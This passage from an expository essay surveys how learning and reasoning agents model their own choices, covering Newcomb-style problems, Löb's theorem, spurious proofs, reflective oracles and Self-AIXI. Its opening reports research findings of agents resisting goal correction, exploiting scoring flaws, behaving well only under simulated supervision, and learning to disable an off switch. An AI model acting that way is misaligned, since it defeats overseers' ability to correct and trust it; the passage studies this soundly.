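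This result is a problem if the original goals are wrong, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. The agent may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected reward. A third type, the "hedonistic" agent, values each future step by the goals it will have then. Its best plan is to adopt a goal that gives every outcome the highest score. A chess program of this type might drop the goal of winning, whereas a realistic one would keep it because it would foresee winning fewer games without it.

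Sometimes a supervisor or a fault changes an agent's acts. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied learners in environments that may carry out a different act from the one the learner's policy selects. In one experiment, a program chose between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1 or 3. If the program chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor made the program abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

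| Algorithm | Task chosen | Policy in the simulation | Policy in the real task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Virtual SARSA | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. When the supervisor intervened, Q-learning lowered its estimate for aborting, the act carried out, and continued to value exploitation highly. In its updates, virtual SARSA uses a next act drawn from the policy, and so ignores the supervisor, while empirical SARSA uses the next act carried out. Empirical SARSA therefore learned that choosing the real task led to −3, but it didn't learn to behave differently in that task. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, and they found one that behaved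 well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be preferable here despite earning less, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious.

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues found that SARSA takes account of changes to its actions and Q-learning doesn't. They attributed this to SARSA being on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample to that explanation, because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. In another test, drinking whisky brought a small reward but made many later actions random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank it, and the other two agents avoided it. But the two that avoided the whisky also learned to disable an off switch that a supervisor could use to interrupt them, while Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone.

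### When other agents respond to the policy

On-policy valuation can also go wrong when other agents respond to a program's policy. Human drivers, for example, may cut in front of self-driving cars they know are cautious. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners like Q-learning and SARSA in such settings. It proves that if one of these learners keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other act would be better than the ones it chooses, given that the agent has that policy.

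Their version of Newcomb's problem shows why this can be harmful. Let x be the probability that the program takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, so one-boxing is worth 10x on average and two-boxing is worth 10x + 5. Whatever its policy, the program finds that two-boxing pays 5 more. But the value of the policy as a whole is

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

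which is highest when x = 1. The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. The only ratifiable one always takes both and earns 5, so a learner that settles must settle there.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts the traveller's policy, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always performs the act with the highest estimate can't follow that policy. Skyrms's deliberating traveller can reach a stable state between choosing one city and choosing the other, because her credences can take intermediate values. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some learners do find the optimal policy, which is to play each move a third of the time.

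More recent work compares policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that values each policy by the worst result it could have, given what the program takes to be possible. In their version of Newcomb's problem the opaque box may hold 10 and the other box always holds 1. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the program takes one box with probability x, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)x + 1 − α. The policy is then worth

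10 × [(2α − 1)x + 1 − α] + (1 − x).

Raising x increases this value when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, which means α is above 0.55. The program took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above that threshold and both boxes when it was below. Aryal and colleagues had given the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so their result doesn't show that a program could discover the best policy from its rewards alone.

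Weis, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) trace a related difficulty to the standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning, which treats an agent's policy as separate from its environment. When several agents learn at once, each one's learning changes the environment for the others, so values learned from past rewards may no longer apply.

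## Programs that reason about what they themselves will do

A learner such as SARSA can act on its table of values without predicting which act it will perform next. A program could instead read its own source code and work out what would follow from each act. If the code is deterministic, the program's choice is a mathematical fact that it may be able to prove before acting. The weak thesis then becomes the precise question of how the program can interpret "if I took the other act" once it has proved that it won't take that act.

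Once a program has proved that it won't take an act, neither ordinary logic nor probability theory helps it work out what that act would lead to. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the program can prove that the act would lead to any result at all. In probability theory, the credence in a result given the act is usually calculated as a ratio, which here is 0/0 because the act has probability 0.

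The dominant theories of rational choice make the problem hard to avoid. As Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, they assume logical omniscience, the ability to carry out every relevant calculation. A logically omniscient program that knows its own code also knows what it will do.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show the problem in a choice that should be trivial. A program can take $5 or $10, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Write A for the amount it takes and U for the amount it gets, which is always the same. The program searches for a proof of some sentence of the form

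"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This looks safe, but if the search is long enough, the program takes the 5.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P" only for sentences P that it can also prove outright. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when P is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which any such system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

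Now let P be "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The program can reason about its own code as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search will find.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program will take the 5.
3. It will then get 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It won't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
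6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The search finds this proof, and the program takes the 5. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for programs with limited time and memory.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof", though every step is valid. The program can also prove that if it takes the 10 it gets 10, and both conditionals are true because it never takes the 10. Its mistake is to treat such a conditional as a reason to choose. Ramsey avoided this mistake in the cake case by using a conditional degree of belief, but a program that is certain of its act can't calculate one from the ratio.

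The rule is slightly rigged, since the program takes the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and the 10 if it doesn't. A program that accepted any proof comparing the two acts, and tried short proofs first, would soon find the non-spurious one and take the 10. But spurious proofs can be short too. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, adds a long calculation to the part of the world that pays out the 10. A spurious proof can then be shorter because it can skip the calculation, which a non-spurious proof has to work through.

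Like Velleman's Tamsin, the program takes an action because it has concluded that it will. In Joyce's model of deciding, the value of each option determines which self-fulfilling belief the agent forms, but the program's conclusion is determined by the design of its search, so it can take the worse option.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone offered $5 or $10 may know that she will take the $10, and may even think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still knows that the $5 is worth less. In the comments on *On decision-prediction fixed points*, one reader says that he can know exactly what a chess program will do and still ask what would happen if it made a different move. Another answers that if he were logically omniscient, supposing a different move would produce a contradiction, from which he could prove anything. This suggests that certainty about an act doesn't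 by itself prevent an agent from comparing it with others. The problem comes from how these programs work out the consequences of acts they won't perform.

### Defying proofs about oneself

One repair is the "chicken rule", which makes the program immediately take any act it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, P and the fact that taking the 10 pays 10 together imply that the program won't take the 10. So if P were provable, the rule would make the program take the 10, and step 2 of the spurious proof therefore fails. As long as the program's logic is consistent, the program never finds a proof that triggers the rule.

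*pitfalls with proofs* explains the idea with a robot called Rob. If Rob would obey any proof that he will take a certain act, Löb's theorem makes it possible to prove that he will take any act. A commenter objects that Rob has no option, because if the proof is valid he will take the act. The reply is that what Rob would do if he had such a proof affects whether the proof can exist. He protects himself by being willing to defy such a proof, much as the defiant Bob makes it impossible to show him a correct prediction.

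The chicken rule roughly meets Levi's requirement that each option be a serious possibility, since the program can't prove that it won't take a given option. But this holds only if the program's logic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem prevents the program from proving. Levi also wanted inferior options to remain possible so that an agent could reject them for a reason. The chicken rule keeps them possible by making the program take any option it proves it won't take, regardless of the option's merits.

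The rule also blocks some useful proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies DupocBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, both copies will cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they do, because both will find it. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if the search is long enough, so they do cooperate.

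Since its opponent is a copy, DupocBot has also proved what it will do itself, and it cooperates because of the proof. If it followed the chicken rule, a proof that it would cooperate would make it defect, because the proof would also show that it wouldn't defect. DupocBot looks like a counterexample to the weak thesis, because it is certain of its act before performing it. But it never compares the values of cooperating and defecting, so a defender of the thesis can say that it doesn't deliberate.

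Another approach is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow sentences that refer to themselves. One of these logics, S5, describes the information partitions in Aumann's model of games. In S5, an agent knows that whatever she knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that she knows every sentence, including false ones. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

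### Exploring at random

A program can never be completely certain that its hardware will work, so it may have a small positive credence in every act. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this doesn't guarantee sensible comparisons between acts. They imagine a program that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose going left is worth 5, and going right would be worth 10 to a working program but −100 to a damaged one. Since the program goes right only when damaged, its expected value given that it goes right is −100, however unlikely the damage is. It therefore keeps going left. It satisfies the weak thesis but assigns the wrong value to going right, which is the better option for a working program.

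Random exploration, or "epsilon-exploration", makes a working program take each act with some small probability. If the program faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each act usually leads to. It mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the program take a different act whenever it becomes too sure what it will do, which is a milder form of the chicken rule.

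Exploration forces the program to give each option a positive credence, so it can calculate conditional credences as ratios. Hájek takes conditional credences as basic, so he doesn't need exploration for that purpose. But his approach doesn't by itself determine what those credences should be, and exploration provides evidence for setting them. Without it, a program that always took the 5 could remain certain that the 10 would pay nothing, and never find out otherwise.

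The comparison with Hájek's view is imperfect. His diner has a credence of 0.7 in ordering red while she is deciding, but an exploring program needs a positive credence even in an act it has firmly rejected, because a random step may override its choice. Levi could treat the random step as outside the program's control and still deny that the program should have a credence about what it will choose.

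Exploration can be dangerous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an exploring agent would eventually press it. The post suggests instead that agents experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk.

An exploratory act may also have different consequences from the same act done as a policy. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might gain from a single random theft, since the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing it, but the agent would not get the job if its policy were to steal.

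*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure in a version of Newcomb's problem, where a program earns a large bonus if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows only what the program knows, so its prediction doesn't depend on whether the program is about to explore. The program therefore learns from exploring to take the 10 and misses the bonus, much as Bell and colleagues' learners came to take both boxes.

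### Being unsure what one's own code will do

A program may also be uncertain because it hasn't finished calculating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Someone who knows the code but hasn't done the calculation is uncertain of the answer, but can find it just by thinking. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

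Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 0.5. Their criterion is roughly that no trading strategy a computer can run efficiently should make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They found an algorithm that meets this criterion and proved that it learns many patterns before it can prove them. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being a 7. They call the algorithm impractical because it is inefficient and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run.

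Such a program can have a credence of 0.7 that it will take a certain act, because it hasn't yet worked out what its code will do. This fits Hájek's point that even someone certain of choosing rationally may need time to work out which option is rational. Ramsey's view of choice fits the program less well, because the program treats its own act as a calculation whose result it can estimate.

Logical induction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem on its own. *Two Major Obstacles* describes a trader who starts with most of the money in the market and spends it all on conditional bets that taking the 5 will pay 5 and taking the 10 will pay 0. These bets set the prices, so the program takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were correct, and those about the 10 are cancelled because the program didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time. The post therefore considers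 adding exploration, which has the drawbacks already described. A commenter says that a logical inductor would take the 10 if it were suitably consistent and gave probability 1 to whatever it had proved, but this doesn't help when a program can't prove what its actions will pay.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe an agent that is certain it will always follow its decision rule but needn't know which acts the rule will select. They prove that, under several further assumptions, the agent has no reason to modify its later choices. In this model, an agent can be certain of its own rationality without violating the weak thesis. But one of the assumptions requires the agent to estimate how good its best act will be before it knows which act that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They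 also say that logical induction doesn't yet support the kind of decision theory they need.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat showed that the chicken rule can itself lead to a spurious proof. *Troll Bridge* presents this result as a story in which a program can either cross a bridge, worth 10 if the bridge holds, or wade through a stream, worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10, if the program crosses for a bad reason.

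In one version, the program crosses if its credence that it will cross is 0, which is a form of the chicken rule. It wades if its credence that it will wade is 0. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and wades if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the program crosses because of the chicken rule. The program is certain of anything it can prove, and it reasons as follows:

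1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Suppose I do cross.
3. Crossing had an expected utility of −10, which is less than 0, so I can only have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing gets me −10, then crossing does get me −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, crossing gets me −10.

The program refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It isn't weighing a small risk that its logic is faulty, since if it gave that risk a probability of one in a million, crossing would be worth 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 10 = 9.99998. Given its certainty, it would refuse even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001.

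Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to the post, a logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. A learner that doesn't reason logically avoids this problem and can keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well.

One commenter defends the refusal to cross, arguing that a program that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and that such a proof would show its logic is inconsistent. The post's author finds this more reasonable for a program that acts only on proofs than for one that can weigh risks. He or she compares the program to someone who avoids smoking because it is a sign of a disease, even though it doesn't cause the disease. Price's agent probabilities would leave out this kind of evidence.

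*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that a program should keep its estimates of what an act would bring about separate from its conditional expectations. Even if the program supposed it had proved that crossing would get it −10, it could still estimate that crossing would get it 10. It might then have crossed for a good reason, so step 3 would fail. The post argues that the two kinds of estimate should still agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the program a set of bets on which it was certain to lose money. The post doesn't construct a program that works this way.

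The philosopher Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that an agent should evaluate an option by assuming that it is compatible with the facts her decision doesn't affect. For the program choosing between $5 and $10, those facts would presumably include its source code and the truths of arithmetic. If the program assumes that taking the $10 is compatible with them, it can conclude that taking the $10 would get it $10. But if it has already proved that it will take the $5, the assumption contradicts that result, and the program still needs a way to reason from the assumption without being able to prove every statement.

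## Formal agents that predict their own policy

A program that proves what it will do has trouble reasoning about the actions it won't take. It could instead assign probabilities to its own actions and update those probabilities as it observes what it does. But its actions may depend on the probabilities it assigns, so it isn't obvious that a program can have an accurate model of its own policy.

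Much of the work on this question starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and revises the weights by Bayes's rule as observations and rewards come in. If h is the history so far, a an act and e what the agent observes next, it predicts e by averaging over the environments ν:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a).

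AIXI picks the act with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will act optimally from then on. Its formula contains a probability for each observation given each act, but none for the acts themselves. AIXI therefore conforms to the strong thesis, much as Spohn's ordinary models do, and it has no credences about its later acts either.

AIXI also can't predict agents like itself. It isn't computable, so no environment it considers can contain another AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter suggested treating the agent's acts as random variables, like its observations, and conditioning on them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind that Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied. The agent's hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn from some sequences of acts and observations.

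### Asking an oracle about oneself

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) removed this obstacle in *Reflective Oracles* by imagining programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", and M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

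The random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and x would be 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and x would be 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, because M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer by tossing a coin.

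The defiant Bob could prove any forecast wrong because he read an exact figure and reacted to it. M can estimate its own probability as closely as it likes by querying different values of p, but it can never confirm the exact figure, because the answers are random when p equals that probability.

Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that one oracle can answer every such question consistently. A complete list of guesses gives the oracle's probability of saying yes to each question and each program's probability of outputting 1. The rules above turn any such list into a set of permitted lists. The required answer jumps from no to yes as a program's probability passes p, so a fixed-point theorem for continuous functions wouldn't apply. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers rules that permit a set of values, provided that each set is non-empty and has no gaps and that the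 rule has a closed graph. When a program's probability is exactly p, the oracle may say yes with any probability from 0 to 1, which fills in the jump. The theorem then guarantees a list that is among its own permitted lists, and this list describes a reflective oracle.

An agent can use the oracle to choose. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15. Let the utilities be 1 and 0.75. The agent refers to a program that outputs 1 with probability

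(u(act 1) − u(act 0) + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, gets the answer "no", and performs act 0. It could also begin by asking the oracle which act it is going to perform. As long as it ignored the reply when choosing, the oracle's answer would be "act 0", and the agent would still compare $20 with $15. Knowing its act in advance doesn't spoil this comparison the way it did in the five-and-ten problem, because Fallenstein and colleagues give the agent a separate model of what each act would cause, so it doesn't have to work this out from its own code. A defender of the weak thesis can still say that the oracle has done the deliberating.

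When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some oracle makes them play it. In Chicken, Ann would yield and Bob would drive on under one oracle, and each would yield with probability 2/3 under another. In the second case, Ann can have a credence of 2/3 that she will yield, even though yielding and driving on are equally good for her. Levi had said that when two options tie, their values don't determine the betting rate for each. Here the oracle determines the rate, but nothing in Ann's own reasoning favours 2/3.

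### A class that contains its own best policies

An agent that learns by Bayes's rule also needs a guarantee that it gives some positive probability to the policies other agents actually follow. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if players in a repeated game meet this condition, which they called a "grain of truth", they learn to predict one another and come close to a Nash equilibrium. The condition is hard to meet because a player's best policy depends on which policies she considers possible for the others. If the others don't consider her best policy possible, adding it to the policies they consider changes their own best policies, which may then be missing from the ones she considers.

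*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) identifies a large class that contains its own best policies: everything that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. It also proves that agents that know neither the game nor the other players still approach a Nash equilibrium if they all use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as would be best in that environment, and then picks again. The random choices make it explore. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike notes that an ordinary Bayesian agent may keep playing badly in an unknown environment, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where constant defection is also an equilibrium.

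*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game and don't need Thompson sampling. It also showed that some of the oracles involved are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right values, although it can never determine how close its current guess is.

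A 2001 impossibility result by Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young seems to conflict with that of Wyeth and colleagues. It concerns games such as Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young showed that if the payoffs shift by small random amounts, the players almost never find both acts exactly equally good. They therefore have no reason to randomize, and either they fail to predict each other or they act irrationally. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is too small to allow every such shift, and that the oracle influences the players' expectations enough to make the two acts exactly equal. The answer is correct, but the equilibrium then depends on an exact balance that real players would have no way to arrange.

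### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, gave AIXI a model of its own policy. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's average over environments and adds an average over policies π that it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) × π(a | h).

At each step, the agent performs the act with the highest expected reward, assuming that ζ correctly predicts its later acts. This is on-policy valuation, and the agent optimizes only the present act.

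Take a program in Professor Procrastinate's position, with the same payoffs of 10 for writing the review, 0 for accepting without writing it and 6 for declining. It thinks it is equally likely to be following a diligent policy, which writes 90% of the time after accepting, or a lazy one, which writes 10% of the time. Its credence that it would write is then 0.5, so accepting is worth 5 and it declines. But if it once accepted and wrote the review, its credence in the diligent policy would rise to

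(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9,

and its credence that it would write next time would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Accepting would then be worth 8.2.

The divisor in that calculation is the program's credence, just before it writes, that it will write. This option-credence plays no part in the choice, since the program writes only because writing is worth more than not writing. To that extent, Levi was right to call such credences an epiphenomenon. But the credence also lets the program conditionalize on its own choice, which Hájek said the strong thesis makes impossible, and so improve its predictions of later choices.

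A follower of Spohn could have the program store a separate set of weights for each available act, without any probability that the program will perform it. The program would make the same choices. But it would have to remove a probability from its model each time it came to choose, because an act that it assigned a probability yesterday, as a future act, may be one of its options today.

In this example, accepting gives the program no evidence about which policy it is following. Suppose instead that the diligent policy accepts 80% of the time and the lazy one 20%. If the program supposes that it accepts, its credence in the diligent policy is 0.8, and its credence that it will write is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Accepting is now worth 7.4, so the program should accept, partly because accepting would be evidence that it will later write. One formula in Catt and colleagues' paper leaves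 out this update. Wyeth and colleagues think this was unintended, since it would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist, whereas the rest of the paper treats it as an evidential one.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's as it interacts with the true environment. The theorem requires that

- the true environment is among those the agent considers,
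- the agent's own policy is among the policies in ζ, and
- the agent is "sensible off-policy".

The last condition means, roughly, that the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance isn't much greater after acts it avoids than after acts it performs. If each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the condition allows the shortfall to be up to about 11% greater on average. The procrastinating program shows why a condition like this matters. If it always declines, it never observes what it would do after accepting, so its credence of 0.5 that it would write may never improve.

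Catt and colleagues assumed the second condition and conjectured that the third usually holds. Wyeth and colleagues established the second by drawing both the policies and the environments from their oracle class. Meulemans and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the third condition holds for any combination of classes.

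*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the need for the third condition by making Self-AIXI explore. If the procrastinating program acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes accepts. It then writes with probability 0.95, because half of its random actions are also to write, so it can learn that accepting is worth 9.5. Kim and Lee prove that an exploring Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small distance of the best possible performance, and that this distance depends on how much it explores.

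Kim and Lee also describe an agent called AIQI that has no explicit model of its policy or its environment. It predicts only how much reward will follow each act. These predictions depend on what it will do later, so AIQI needs a grain of truth about itself, but it assigns no probability to its present act. They prove that it too eventually comes close to the best possible performance. An agent can therefore learn to act well with or without option-credences, so neither side of the dispute can claim that good decisions require its view.

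Option-credences can be useful in practice. Game-playing programs such as MuZero search through possible future moves, which takes a lot of computation, so they train a model to predict which acts the search will select. They then use the model to narrow later searches. This is close to Rabinowicz's suggestion that option-credences can guide a person's attention. When Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two ideal agents, the self-predicting one did better than the planner in three environments and equally well in two. Spohn could accept all this, because he thinks decision theory should leave out the process of deliberating.

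### Mistaking one's own acts for evidence

A model that predicts both acts and observations can draw false conclusions from its own acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns to predict the expert's acts and their results without being told where the prize is.

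As a prediction of the expert, the model is accurate. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has chosen box 1, it is certain that the prize is there. Now let the model choose for itself by picking a box with the probabilities it has learned. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, then

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

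The model would have assigned box 2 just as high a probability if it had chosen that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on the prize's location, which the model's choice does not.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the model can sell the box unopened for 6. The deluded model assigns the box a value of 10 and keeps it, but the box is worth 5 on average, so the model should sell it.

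The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, which can change what comes after it but is no evidence about what came before:

P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2.

This step, which also turns observed frequencies into Price's agent probabilities, requires knowledge of the causal order. If someone had put the prize in whichever box the model chose, the model would be right to be certain of finding it there, and we couldn't tell from a record of choices and prizes alone whether the prize had been placed that way. If the model can see where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same result. Eells similarly argued, about Newcomb's problem, that people who know their own beliefs and desires learn nothing more from their choice.

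The remedy stops the model from treating its choice as evidence about the prize, but lets it keep its credence of 1/2 that it will choose box 1. Ortega and colleagues note that engineers usually avoid the problem by leaving the agent out of the probabilistic model and using its acts only to select which probabilities apply. Spohn's ordinary models work the same way. So the strong thesis protects against self-delusion, but the remedy is a less drastic way to do so.

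### Agents that are part of what they predict

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately let an agent treat its own acts as evidence. Their embedded agent considers "universes", each of which describes both the agent's behaviour and everything else, so observing its own act can change its beliefs about the other agents around it. In Self-AIXI, by contrast, the agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment.

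To choose, the agent predicts what would follow from each act, treating its performance of the act as evidence. These predictions are conditional probabilities that must be defined for every act, so Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that every possible history keeps a positive probability. The weak thesis therefore holds whenever the agent has more than one act available. But if the agent also has a grain of truth, its self-model converges to its actual policy. When that policy is deterministic, the agent's credence in the act it is about to perform comes arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The remaining uncertainty keeps the conditional probabilities defined, but it hardly resembles a sense that the choice is open.

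The version of the agent that plans its whole future ignores its self-model when it chooses, as Spohn would advise. Another version plans only a few steps ahead and uses the self-model to predict what it will do after that.

Treating acts as evidence affects how these agents cooperate. Suppose that one of them plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Gilboa's argument used, and that it has credence s that the other player will do whatever it does. Then

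cooperating is worth 2s,

defecting is worth 1 × s + 3 × (1 − s) = 3 − 2s,

so it cooperates if s is above 0.75. Against an exact copy of itself, s is 1. A causal decision theorist will object that the agent's act doesn't influence its copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second is a reason of convenience, and Ortega and colleagues' boxes show how it can mislead.

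An embedded agent could start with the same delusion about the boxes, but if it faced them repeatedly, it would find a frog about half the time. A grain of truth means that one of its hypotheses correctly describes its choices as unconnected with the prize, and the agent would come to favour that hypothesis. Repeated experience would not weaken a belief that two copies of a program are connected, because the copies do act alike.

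Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if the agent's initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about everything else, it behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't treat its acts as evidence. This corresponds to Ramsey's view that a person's present choice is irrelevant, from her own point of view, to anything it doesn't affect. They argue that such independence is unnatural, because a universe containing two similar agents takes less information to describe than one containing two different ones. An agent that favours simple hypotheses will therefore always start with beliefs that connect its policy to its environment. This argument concerns which initial beliefs are reasonable, and a follower of Ramsey can reply that it applies to someone observing the agent and not to the agent as it chooses.

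When embedded agents with a grain of truth interact, each one's policy comes close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with the others'. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "subjective embedded equilibrium". They based it partly on Spohn's 2003 work on equilibria between players whose acts depend on one another.

### What the proofs take for granted

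Most of these results rely on a reflective oracle, and the results about several agents require every agent to consult the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players, since two consistent oracles can break ties differently. They suggest that members of a common culture might come close to sharing an oracle. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent predicting itself, because it needs to agree only with itself. Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative to reflective oracles, a universal predictor that can make predictions about programs that use it.

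The theorems also guarantee only that an agent's predictions of its acts will eventually be accurate along the history it lives through, but a person choosing between two jobs may face such a decision just once or twice.

A more basic difference from the diner is that these agents never spend time making up their minds. At each step they instantly calculate the value of every act, however much computation that takes, and perform the best one. If Self-AIXI has a credence of 0.7 that it will perform an act, that is because it doesn't know which policy it is following, or because the policy is random. The diner's uncertainty about ordering the red wine comes at least partly from not having finished comparing it with the white. The proofs establish that an agent can consistently have credences about its own act until it chooses, but they don't cover credences that change as the agent deliberates.

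## How well people and language models predict their own behaviour

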